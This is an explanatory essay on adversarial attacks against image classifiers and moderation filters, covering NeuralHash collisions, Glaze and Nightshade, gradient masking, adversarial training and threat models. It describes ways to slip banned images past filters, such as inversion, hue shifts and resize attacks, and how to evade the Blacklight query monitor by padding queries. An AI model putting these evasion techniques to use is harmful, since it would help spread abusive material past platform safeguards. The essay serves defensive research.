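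The clearest case of people outside a company computing gradients on its actual model came in 2021. That August, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would use NeuralHash, a neural network that turns a picture into a 96-bit fingerprint, and compare the result with a list of the known images' fingerprints. NeuralHash was supposed to give resized or compressed copies the same fingerprint as the original.

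The network first produces a list of 128 numbers, $g(x)$. The program then multiplies it by 96 fixed lists of weights, $s_1$ to $s_{96}$, and keeps only the signs:

$$b_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_i \cdot g(x) \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the bits were independent coin tosses, an unrelated picture would match a given fingerprint about once in $8 \times 10^{28}$ tries. But Apple had already included a version of the network in its operating systems, and about two weeks after the announcement, a programmer published instructions for extracting it. Within about a day, others produced a collision, two unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. Programs for making more collisions soon followed, which replaced the abrupt change from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve that has a useful gradient, and adjusted one picture until all 96 signs matched the other's.

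Researchers and programmers did this to test or criticise Apple's plan. The attack was white-box, because they computed exact gradients of the extracted model, and targeted, because a harmless picture had to match one particular fingerprint. A malicious person might have used it to make an innocent user look suspicious or to swamp Apple's reviewers. Someone hiding a banned picture would instead have wanted to change its fingerprint, which is much easier because changing one bit is enough. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) found that both gradient methods and standard image edits could change NeuralHash's fingerprints.

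Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one. It also planned to act only after about 30 matches, and to check them with a second, secret fingerprint and human reviewers. Apple never launched the system and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan. The NeuralHash case shows how quickly capable people will use gradients once they have the weights and a motive, but no criminal is known to have gained anything from such an attack.

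### Glaze and Nightshade

Far more people have used gradients through Glaze, an application that a team at the University of Chicago released in 2023. Its users are artists who do not want image generators to imitate their style. Glaze first makes a copy of the artwork in a very different style, $x_T$. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the original that makes an image network $\Phi$ produce nearly the same numbers for the altered artwork as for the copy:

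$$\min_\delta\; \|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x_T)\|_2^2 + \alpha \max\left(d(x, x+\delta) - p,\, 0\right)$$

Here $d$ estimates how different the two pictures look to a person, and the second term penalises differences above the limit $p$. The network $\Phi$ comes from a publicly available image generator, which stands in for whatever generator someone might later train on the artwork. The application computes the gradient separately for each picture, usually on the artist's own computer, and the artist only has to choose a strength.

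Nightshade, which the same team released in January 2024, uses a similar calculation more aggressively. It might alter a picture of a dog so that a generator trained on it learns to associate "dog" with the features of a cat. In NIST's terms, both tools are closer to poisoning than to evasion, because they are meant to affect a model during training. "Attacker" is also an odd word for the artists who use them to protect their own work. People have downloaded the two applications millions of times, so gradients are computed to mislead models outside laboratories too, though most of these users have never had to think about a gradient.

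Their protection has proved fragile. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that simple steps, such as adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with an ordinary upscaling model, largely defeated Glaze and similar tools. In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues trained a network to recognise and subtract the changes such tools make, and reported that it detected Nightshade's changes almost perfectly. An artist can't take back a published picture, so anyone who copied it can wait for a better way to remove the protection. The uploader has an easier task, because a banned picture only has to pass the filter the platform uses that day.

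### Proving how an image was made

We know about the gradients in Glaze and NeuralHash because the developers published their methods. It is much harder for an investigator to tell from a suspicious picture alone whether someone used gradients to make it. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that digital forensics might help, and the linear filter shows how a test could work.

An investigator who has both the original picture and the altered one can subtract them to get the change $\delta$, then compare it with the gradient of a model the attacker might have used. For random noise in a 224 by 224 picture, the cosine between the two would typically be about 1/388 in size, or 0.0026. A cosine of 0.1 would be nearly 39 times as large, far too large to explain by chance. Originals are sometimes available. In Yuan and colleagues' collection, 3,981 of the 4,353 adverts shared explicit content with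 at least one other picture, so an investigator might find a cleaner copy to subtract.

A low cosine would rule out little, because the attacker may have used a different model or the platform may have resized or compressed the picture afterwards. A high cosine could also be misleading. Warnecke and Rieck found that edges overlap with the regions a network relies on, so an ordinary sharpening filter might score above chance. The investigator would have to compare the picture with ordinary edits as well as with random noise.

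A convincing match could show that someone had fitted the picture to a particular model, but it would not prove that they had computed a gradient. An attacker working by trial and error would leave much the same trace. SimBA, for example, uses no gradient, yet on a linear filter it moves each value in the same direction as FGSM. To tell the two methods apart, an investigator would need the attacker's program or the target's record of queries.

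## Whether resistance to gradient attacks protects against ordinary edits

If a defence against gradient attacks also worked against blurring and colour inversion, a platform would not need to know which methods its uploaders use. Many researchers test defences only against gradient attacks because they consider an attacker who can compute gradients the most dangerous kind, so a defence that stops this attacker should stop everyone else.

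### The argument for testing with gradients

An attacker with a model's weights can do everything an attacker without them can, including adding random noise. Carlini (2024) makes this argument in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, as part of a dispute over SABRE, a defence that cleans up each picture before a classifier processes it.

SABRE's developers claimed that their defence cut the success rate of the best attacks on small colour photographs from 29% to 11%. Carlini found that their test program had replaced the gradient of the cleaning step with a crude estimate, even though a better one was available. When he removed that line of code, accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The developers told him that attacks without gradients were outside their threat model. Carlini replied that this could not be right, because anyone who can calculate a gradient can ignore it and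 watch only how the loss changes.

The argument can be made exact. Let $S(x)$ be the set of all altered versions of a picture $x$ that the attacker is allowed to submit. The classifier's worst-case accuracy is

$$R(S) = P\left[f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \in S(x)\right]$$

An attacker limited to $S$ cannot push accuracy below $R(S)$, whatever they know. Knowing the weights only makes it easier to find the versions that fool the classifier.

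This is true of attackers but not of particular attack programs. A program may miss a successful change that exists, so testing with it gives only an upper limit on $R(S)$. In the rotation experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, ten random tries lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did. A defender who ran only the gradient attack would have overestimated the networks' safety, but an attacker with the weights could have made the ten random tries too.

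### Defences that hid the gradient

Developers of defences have often mistaken a failed gradient attack for real resistance. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year. All nine claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, a form of the gradient masking described earlier. They defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's developers had set.

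They found three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient, and a way around each:

- The defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the colour values. The attacker runs this step as usual but pretends, when calculating the gradient, that it left the picture unchanged.
- The defence changes the picture at random before classifying it. The attacker averages the gradient over many random changes.
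- The defence repeats a calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables that avoid the repetition.

One of the defeated defences cleaned up ImageNet photographs in much the same spirit as SABRE. Its accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason: a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps, random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses, or an attack that may change the picture without limit does not always succeed.

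### Changes outside the budget

The argument covers what the attacker knows, but it assumes that both attackers choose from the same set of changes. The set that researchers usually test doesn't include colour inversion. Inversion turns a colour value of 40 into 215, a change of 175 levels, while a common test allows at most 8. An inverted picture stays within that limit only if every colour value in the original lies between 124 and 131, meaning the picture is almost uniformly grey. A guarantee for changes of up to 8 levels therefore doesn't cover the inversion of an ordinary photograph.

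A budget large enough to allow inversion also allows changes that destroy the picture. Inversion can change a colour value by up to 255 levels and still leave the content recognisable. But if the attacker can change each value by 128 levels, they can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

The argument becomes valid again if the defender anticipates inversion and adds it to $S$. An attacker with the weights may then also invert the picture, and will do at least as well as someone who can only invert it.

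### Adversarial training

Resistance to small changes could still help with large ones in practice, even without a guarantee. Most evidence on this comes from adversarial training, which was also the approach behind the two defences that did not hide their gradients in the 2018 study. It chooses the weights by solving

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y,\, \theta)\right]$$

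The inner part finds the most damaging change $\delta$ within the budget for each training picture. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss on these altered pictures. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of pictures, then updates the weights using the results. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about 11 gradient calculations instead of one.

The linear filter shows why this need not help against inversion. The most damaging small change lowers the total $z$ of an unsafe picture by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training therefore favours filters for which $z$ is large compared with $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Inversion replaces each value $x_i$ with $1-x_i$, which changes the total from $z$ to $W - z$, where $W$ is the sum of the weights.

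Suppose two filters both give an unsafe picture a total of 3, and the absolute values of each filter's weights add up to 60. A change of up to 8 levels can lower either total by at most 1.9, so both filters still label the picture unsafe. If one filter's weights add up to 20, its total for the inverted picture is 17, and it still labels the picture unsafe. If the other's add up to −10, its total is −13, and it labels the inverted picture safe. The two filters are therefore equally resistant to small changes to this picture but label the inverted version differently.

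### How far protection carries over

Experiments on real networks have found that training against one kind of change can help or harm resistance to others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks against five kinds of attack and tested each network on all five. Three attacks changed colour values, each under a different limit, one changed the picture's JPEG encoding, and one warped the picture as if it were printed on rubber. Training against strong warping improved the networks' resistance to it but weakened their resistance to the other four attacks.

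Later that year, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measured how well adversarial training protects against six attacks left out of the training, including artificial fog and snow. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on 100 of ImageNet's labels. A score of 100 for an attack means the network did as well as networks trained specifically against that attack.

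| Trained against | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against limited changes to each value | Average score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Changes of up to 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Changes of up to 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Changes of up to 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Changes with an overall length of up to 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

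Training against changes of up to 4 levels tripled the average score on the other attacks. Larger budgets improved the usual measure of robustness but lowered the average score on the other attacks. A developer who looked only at the third column would pick a budget of 16, which protects less against unfamiliar attacks than a budget of 4 and lowers ordinary accuracy by nine more points.

The training in the last row limits the length of the whole change instead of the change to each value. A length of 2,400 spread evenly over the picture is about 6 levels per value, but the attacker can concentrate it in fewer places. This training transferred best to other attacks, improving scores substantially on all of them except fog. Training against both kinds of limit at once took twice the computation and raised the average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

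Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rewrote the 2019 paper under the same title, with a harder test that used all 1,000 ImageNet labels and eight attacks. Some of the attacks look like ordinary edits. One lowers the picture's resolution in blocks, and another greys it and shifts its colour channels in horizontal bars. The figures below are plain accuracies, not scores relative to special training.

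| Network | Unaltered pictures | Changes of up to 4 levels | Average over eight other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against changes of up to 8 levels | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against changes of limited length | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
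| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy by about 20 points and raised its accuracy against the other attacks by 8 to 12 points. On the attack that lowers resolution, training against changes of up to 8 levels raised accuracy only from 0.3% to 5.2%. ConvNeXt-V2, a newer and larger network trained on many more pictures, got every picture wrong under the standard gradient attack but did better on the eight other attacks than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. A network can therefore resist other changes without resisting small gradient-based ones, and ranking networks by one kind of resistance can reverse their ranking by the other.

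These tests differ from what the uploader does, because the researchers used PGD to optimise every attack, including the snow. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the same effects without optimisation did only moderate damage. They also found that accuracy on the unoptimised versions followed accuracy on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of accidental blur and noise, whereas the optimised versions behaved more like ordinary gradient attacks. The low accuracies in the table probably exaggerate the danger from plain edits. None of the eight attacks is colour inversion, so these tests don't measure how adversarial training affects accuracy on that edit.

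### The DUMB follow-ups

In the DUMB experiments, Alecci and colleagues varied how well the attacker's substitute matched the target, but the targets had no adversarial training. Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, extended the tests to networks with several kinds of adversarial training. They used 13 attacks on three image tasks and ran more than 130,000 evaluations, about ten times as many as before. They measured how much of an attack's success the training removes:

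$$\mathrm{AMR} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{before} - \mathrm{ASR}_{after}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{before}}$$

If training reduces an attack's success rate from 40% to 10%, the attack mitigation rate is 75%. If the success rate instead rises to 50%, the mitigation rate is −25%, meaning that training made the model more vulnerable to that attack. Which training works best depends on the model, the data and what the attacker has access to.

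Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the same approach to programs that judge whether a picture of a face is genuine. They trained five detectors on one collection of real and fake faces, then tested them on that collection and on a second whose fakes were made by a different method. They attacked the detectors with FGSM, PGD and FPBA, a gradient attack that also alters the picture's frequencies. Each attack could change a colour value by at most 9 levels. The table gives average success rates for all three.

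| Detector's training | Familiar collection, same design as substitute | Familiar collection, different design | New collection, same design | New collection, different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| With PGD examples | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| With examples from all three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| With all three attacks, made on all five designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

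On the familiar collection, the training worked well, especially with varied examples. On the new one, none of the three kinds of training lowered the attacks' average success rate. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had fitted too closely to the alterations they saw in training. However, the success rate counts every attacked picture the detector gets wrong, apparently including those it would have got wrong without the attack. A detector that guessed between "real" and "fake" would be wrong about half the time, so the rates near 50% may partly reflect poor detection of the new fakes.

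The 1.1% also comes from test pictures that Serrano and colleagues made on the original detectors and did not recalculate after retraining. An attacker with the retrained weights would compute new gradients and probably do much better. On the detectors trained with PGD examples, PGD succeeded about 0.1% of the time and the simpler FGSM about 31%, which is one of the warning signs from 2018. These detectors seem to have learned to handle PGD's old alterations without becoming resistant to all changes of that size.

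When the researchers trained on two of the attacks and tested on the third, the third succeeded 30 to 36% of the time on the familiar collection, even with a substitute model of the same design. All three attacks use gradients and the same budget. Since protection carries over only partly between such similar attacks, a platform has little reason to assume that it extends to inversion.

The training barely lowered the detectors' scores on unaltered pictures. On the familiar collection, they scored 94.3 to 95.5, compared with 95.4 after ordinary training, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. ResNet-50 lost about 20 points of accuracy in the ImageNet tests, but the developers trained it only on altered pictures, whereas four-fifths of the detectors' training pictures were unaltered.

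### Robust models as substitutes

Adversarial training can also help the attacker. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared adversarially trained and ordinary versions of 36 network designs. Their main test used four small networks as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, with both versions of each. They changed each pixel value in 2,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 16 levels and measured how many photographs the targets still classified correctly.

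| Substitute | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |

The hardened targets did better than the ordinary ones when the attacker used an ordinary substitute, but worse when the attacker used a hardened one. Awad and colleagues think adversarial training makes different networks rely on similar features. In the linear example, this would raise the cosine between the substitute's gradient and the target's, so the attacker would need a smaller change.

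Hardened networks often have lower accuracy even before any attack, so comparing the two columns is not quite fair. Comparing results within each column is sounder because the targets are the same. Switching to a hardened substitute lowered accuracy by 35 points for hardened targets and by only 6 for ordinary ones. Attackers can download hardened models too, so a platform that tests its hardened filter only with ordinary substitutes could greatly overestimate the filter's safety.

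### Training on edited pictures

To protect against ordinary edits, a defender can add edited pictures to the training set under their original labels. This requires no gradient attacks during training and often lowers accuracy only a little. AugMix, for example, blends several randomly edited copies of each training picture. In the 2019 tests by Kang and colleagues, it raised ResNet-50's average score on the six unfamiliar attacks from 13.2 to 23.2, and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 94.2% to 95.1%.

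Adversarial training gave much larger gains on the same attacks, so AugMix can't replace it against an attacker who optimises. AugMix scored only 6.1 against small gradient-based changes, compared with 2.7 for ordinary training. But the uploader doesn't optimise, and may find a network trained on many blurred and recoloured pictures harder to fool than one trained only on PGD's output.

Adversarial training can also be combined with PixMix, which blends training pictures with fractals and other complex patterns. Kaufmann and colleagues found that, on small colour photographs, adding PixMix raised accuracy against unfamiliar attacks from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 89.3% to 91.4%.

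Training on a list of edits may not help with an edit that is missing from the list. A network trained on normal and inverted pictures could learn two sets of skin colours instead of learning to rely on shape. An uploader could then shift every hue a quarter turn around the colour wheel, which would produce colours that belong to neither set. The developer can add hue shifts to the list once they appear, but retraining the filter takes more work than moving the slider that shifts the hues.

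### Undoing edits before classification

A platform can instead convert every upload to a standard form, so that the classifier receives the same input for the edited picture as for the original. For inversion, it could replace each colour value with its distance from 127.5. Inversion turns 40 into 215, and both are 87.5 away. But the classifier could then no longer tell dark areas from light ones in any picture, and would need retraining on the converted pictures. Converting every upload to greyscale would make the greyscale edit harmless, but would also remove colour information from every picture.

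Other corrections conflict with each other. Smoothing removes noise, as Hosseini and colleagues found with Google's service in 2017, but it makes a blurred picture blurrier. Sharpening partly reverses blur but amplifies noise. A platform could first estimate which edit someone has applied, but wrong estimates would damage ordinary pictures.

Such cleaning steps do badly against gradient-based attacks. One gave no protection on ImageNet once Athalye and colleagues accounted for it in their gradient calculations. The same step might still stop someone who adds salt-and-pepper noise in a photo editor, because that person calculates no gradients. A platform that tests only with gradient-based attacks can therefore reject a defence that would work against most of its uploaders, or trust one that would not.

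### Checking several versions

A filter can also classify several versions of each upload and block it if any version looks unsafe. In the 2026 moderation audit, checking an inverted copy of each upload would have caught essentially every picture that inversion got past Amazon's service.

The number of versions to check grows quickly as uploaders vary the edit. If someone inverts only the red channel, neither the upload nor its full inversion will match the original. Each of the three channels can be inverted or not, which gives eight possibilities, and the channels can be in any of six orders, so covering every combination takes 48 checks per picture. Including the 31 rotation angles that Engstrom and colleagues searched raises the total to 1,488.

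Every extra check also makes the filter more likely to block a harmless picture. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures each time and its mistakes are independent, two checks flag 2% and 48 checks flag 38%. Real mistakes overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but the classifier may make more of them on strange-looking versions. To block fewer harmless pictures, the platform can require a higher score when it checks altered versions, but it would then miss some edited harmful ones.

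### Human review

Human reviewers don't need a list of edits to recognise pornography in a negative, under heavy noise or behind a gradient-based pattern. An attacker can't hide it from them without also hiding it from the audience. It is hard to decide which pictures to show them, though, because reviewers who handle only doubtful cases will not see a picture that the filter passes with high confidence.

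A platform can choose which pictures to send for human review by comparing the filter's results on different versions of each picture. If the filter passes an upload but flags its inverted copy, a person can look at the upload before the platform blocks anything, which reduces the harm from false alarms. But if a platform receives 10 million pictures a day and the results differ for 0.5% of them, people would have to review 50,000 pictures. At 30 seconds each, that would take 417 hours, or 52 eight-hour shifts, every day. The reviewers would also have to look at a great deal of disturbing material.

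Having people review a small random sample of uploads can reveal edits that no automatic check was designed to catch. If they look at one upload in a thousand, they will almost certainly miss a single disguised picture, but they are much more likely to see one from a spammer who posts in bulk. The largest campaign that Yuan and colleagues found on Tieba used 1,238 edited versions of one image, and a sample taken at that rate would have had about a 71% chance of including at least one. The platform could then add that edit to its training set or its list of versions to check.

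## Which attackers researchers and defenders should test against

A platform's engineers have limited time, so work on gradient attacks leaves less of it for blurred and inverted pictures. Researchers disagree about how to divide that time, partly because they confuse what an attacker knows about a model with what the attacker may do to a picture. An attacker can know every weight and still be willing to change a picture visibly, but most laboratory tests leave out such attackers.

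### Who needs an invisible change

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that people could attack only with changes nobody would detect, and as of July 2018 they had found none. Attackers can deny a subtle change more easily and may get away with it for longer, but if it fails, they can make a more obvious change or start from another picture. Yet well over fifty papers on defences followed roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test picture and may change it only within a small limit.

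A small budget is a poor measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, but the shift may change the colour values along sharp edges by far more than the budget allows.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe attackers who have no original picture to stay close to. A spammer can draw a new advert from scratch, because any advert that gets through will do. Someone on a list of banned visitors can wear any disguise that the guards will take for an ordinary face. A thief unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition can hold up anything, because nobody is watching. The uploader with one specific photograph has less freedom than these attackers, but still far more than the usual budget allows.

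Their best-known example concerns stickers that other researchers designed to make a classifier misread a stop sign, which could cause a self-driving car to crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a person who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Neither method requires knowledge of machine learning, and both work in any light and against any model. Cars must already cope with signs that have blown over, so a classifier that resists invisible changes but misses ordinary signs more often could make the car less safe.

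The example is less convincing for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Human drivers would soon report a missing sign, but a sticker they ignore might stay up for months. However, this attacker only needs the sticker to look harmless, which is a much looser requirement than making an invisible change.

### Testing the whole system

To find out what security researchers were testing, Apruzzese and colleagues analysed all 88 papers about attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021.

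| What the papers did | Share of the 88 |
|---|---|
| Considered only deep learning | 89% |
| Focused on attacks, not defences | 72% |
| Ran their tests on images | 63% |
| Considered evasion | 52% |
| Published their source code | 51% |
| Never mentioned economics | 27% |
| Experimented on real machine-learning systems | 20% |
| Considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |

Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper may be sound and that the gaps appear only across the whole collection. The figures end in 2021, so they don't describe current research. They also come from security conferences, and papers at machine-learning conferences may well use real systems even less often.

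"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" asks researchers to describe what an attacker knows about each component of a system and can do to it. One of the 88 papers it reviews describes an attack on the step that shrinks a picture before the model receives it. The attack makes the small version show something different from the large one. An uploader could use it to make a picture that looks pornographic at full size but harmless at 224 by 224 pixels. The model would label the small picture correctly, so no test of the model alone would find a fault.

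They also want researchers to count costs, including people's time. A defender would first use the attacker's likely costs and earnings to estimate how likely an attack is, then weigh the likely damage against the cost of a defence. This is also a reason to avoid some tests with very weak attackers. If a study assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model but uses an elaborate method, the researchers should check whether that attacker could reach the goal more simply.

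An audit from inside a company supports the wider view. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe attacking machine-learning systems with millions of users. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research and had full access to the systems. They often found the weakness in the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs. For instance, if one model fails to reject an invalid input, the next processes it anyway, and making either model more accurate doesn't solve the problem. They judged unsophisticated attacks more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop.

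Even with full knowledge of the software and the weights, attackers in the audit seldom succeeded on the first attempt. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. This would slow down an attacker without a copy of the system, but someone with a complete copy could make the failed attempts on that copy first.

### When a hardened model pays for itself

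In 2025 Raff and colleagues went further and argued that most companies have no immediate need for a model that resists adversarial examples. They compare the cost of errors with and without such a model. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy that hardening costs, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and their equation has the hardened model err on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The hardened model is then cheaper when

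$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the harm from the attacks that hardening stops, and the right side is the harm from the extra mistakes the hardened model makes on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition becomes $z < pA$. A company with a 95% accurate model that faces attacks in 1% of its inputs should then harden the model only if doing so lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

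Training a hardened model also costs more. If this adds $D$ to the cost of each prediction and all errors cost the same, hardening is worthwhile only if each error costs more than $D/(pA-z)$. With a loss of half a point in the same example, that is about 222 times $D$. Raff and colleagues say that hardening can easily make training 100 to over 1,000 times as expensive. This seems high for the ten-step method described earlier, which takes about 11 times as many gradient calculations.

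The condition can be demanding. In the ImageNet results from the last section, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 54.5%. If one upload in 930 were an attack, the rate at which Yuan and colleagues found disguised adverts, a successful attack would have to do about 370 times as much harm as an ordinary error. A bank might consider a transfer to a fraudster that much worse than making a customer try again. If hardening lowered accuracy by only one point, from 95% to 94%, the required ratio would fall to about ten.

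A stronger objection to hardening, not obvious from the formula, is that the share $p$ should include only attacks that the hardened model would stop. If nearly all attackers blur or invert their pictures, and adversarial training does little against those edits, the benefit almost disappears. On the other hand, Raff and colleagues treat $p$ as fixed, though a model that every attack can fool is likely to attract more attacks.

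They consider white-box evasion impractical against the average company, because someone who has obtained its weights and training data has probably broken into its computers and can do harm more easily in other ways. They call evasion with less knowledge realistic, and cite a 2021 study in which such attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time. The newer transfer methods that Wang and colleagues tested did much better, but under more favourable conditions.

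Raff and colleagues do recommend hardened models for some organisations, including governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also make an exception for products that give customers a copy of the model. For example, outsiders reverse-engineered the antivirus program Cylance and found text that made malicious files look safe to it. Raff and colleagues accept that attackers will eventually succeed against models in general, because companies that fix only their other weaknesses will leave the model as the easiest target.

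Until then, they suggest restricting who can get predictions and having people carefully check a random sample of inputs. The sample helps settle the argument about $p$. If reviewers check 1,000 inputs and find no attacks, the true share of attacks is probably below 0.3%, provided the reviewers can recognise them.

### The case for assuming the worst

Researchers who test against attackers with full knowledge argue that a company can't rely on keeping its model secret, not that such attackers are common. It took about two weeks for someone to publish instructions for extracting NeuralHash, and Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 41% of the mobile apps that used machine learning did nothing to protect their models. A company that has tested only against outsiders will have to start again when its weights leak, while the old model is still in use.

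Attackers also improve, and computing is cheap. Athalye and colleagues called it "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) quotes and disputes this position. But if a defence looks safe only because the tester stopped after a hundred steps, an attacker could break it by running a thousand.

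The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that attackers don't use gradients, for the reasons given earlier.

Gilmer and colleagues' point about the order of play also supports testing in advance. If an attacker's method doesn't depend on the model, the defender can collect examples and train on them. A platform that starts receiving inverted pictures can do this within weeks. An attacker who has the weights can calculate new gradients after each retraining, so last month's examples may be of little use. Ordinary edits are more common, but a platform can correct many of the mistakes they cause after they appear. It therefore has more reason to look for weaknesses to gradient attacks before anyone exploits them.

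These are good reasons to give the attacker full knowledge in a test, but not to limit the attacker to small changes, because that limit would exclude edits such as inversion.

Some researchers known for worst-case testing have also asked for more realism. In a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini judged attacks by whether they contained new ideas, targeted a real system and had a realistic threat model. Carlini proposed content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers as targets. Someone attacking a content filter would have a limited number of queries and wouldn't know the network or how the system prepares images. Carlini favored real systems partly because attacking them shows researchers where existing methods fall short. The attack on Gmail, which Carlini later worked on, showed that a gradient alone was not enough.

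### What outsiders can reach

People who run AI systems can tell us how often attackers could get the access that studies give them. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% said that third parties could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, which a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% said that third parties had the access needed for attacks that don't require the model.

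They also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and compared the answers with the fewest queries that each of 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
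| No answer | 19.1% | |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a range of query limits that hardly occurs in practice. This mismatch matters less than it first appears, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more. In total, 24.1% of respondents allow enough queries for such an attack. But 36.5% allow no queries, and researchers who study only query attacks will learn nothing about those systems.

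The survey may understate the threat from gradient-based attacks. Of the respondents, 48.1% said they further trained someone else's model on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as a good substitute for the company's model, even though the company would correctly report that outsiders can't obtain its own. Another 7.4% accepted inputs from outsiders but returned nothing, so an attacker would also have to use a substitute or guess.

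The respondents worked with many kinds of data, not just images, and each described one project. Grosse and colleagues recruited them through personal contacts, social media and online groups, so the percentages are rough. These figures measure what outsiders could do, not how often anyone did it.

Practitioners' low concern is harder to interpret. Apruzzese and colleagues review several earlier surveys. In one, many developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models. In another, the general view of defences was "Why do so?" This low concern could mean that attacks are rare, or that few people are looking for them.

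### Attackers who get too much for free

Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers expect almost perfect defences but accept implausible attacks. As an example, they examine an attack on software that looks for hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attack assumes that a nurse or doctor has the detection model. In one version, the attacker must also know about 24,700 access requests, or 30% of the hospital's records of such requests for a week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140. An IT employee might have both the model and the records, but could probably bypass the detector.

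They also object that researchers test a model as if nobody were monitoring it. All 31 evasion defences in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used software library from IBM, either filter the model's inputs or make the model more resistant, and none limits what a user who behaves suspiciously can do next.

To show what this leaves out, they ran the Square Attack against networks that classify small colour photographs. Without monitoring, it succeeded in all 100 trials. They then added Blacklight, a monitor that raises an alarm when a query's fingerprint closely matches that of one of the last 50 queries. With Blacklight running, the attack succeeded in 24 trials against an ordinary network and 13 against an adversarially trained one. PGD also did badly, but that result means little because an attacker with the weights would run PGD on their own computer, where the monitor can't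 detect it.

The attacker can evade this monitor by sending harmless pictures between the suspicious ones until the earlier fingerprints drop out of its memory. Eykholt and colleagues report almost complete success once the attacker sends enough of them. On the adversarially trained network, the unmonitored attack took about 15 rounds of queries, so 50 harmless pictures per round would add roughly 770 queries, costing just over a dollar at the 2019 price mentioned earlier. If the monitor stored a million queries, this would take about 15 million queries and cost some $23,000. But the attacker could simply wait if the service was busy, because other customers' pictures might fill that memory in a few hours.

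Such experiments give a defender information that testing the model alone doesn't, because small changes in the surrounding system can raise the price of an attack ten-thousandfold or leave it almost unchanged.

### What each attack costs

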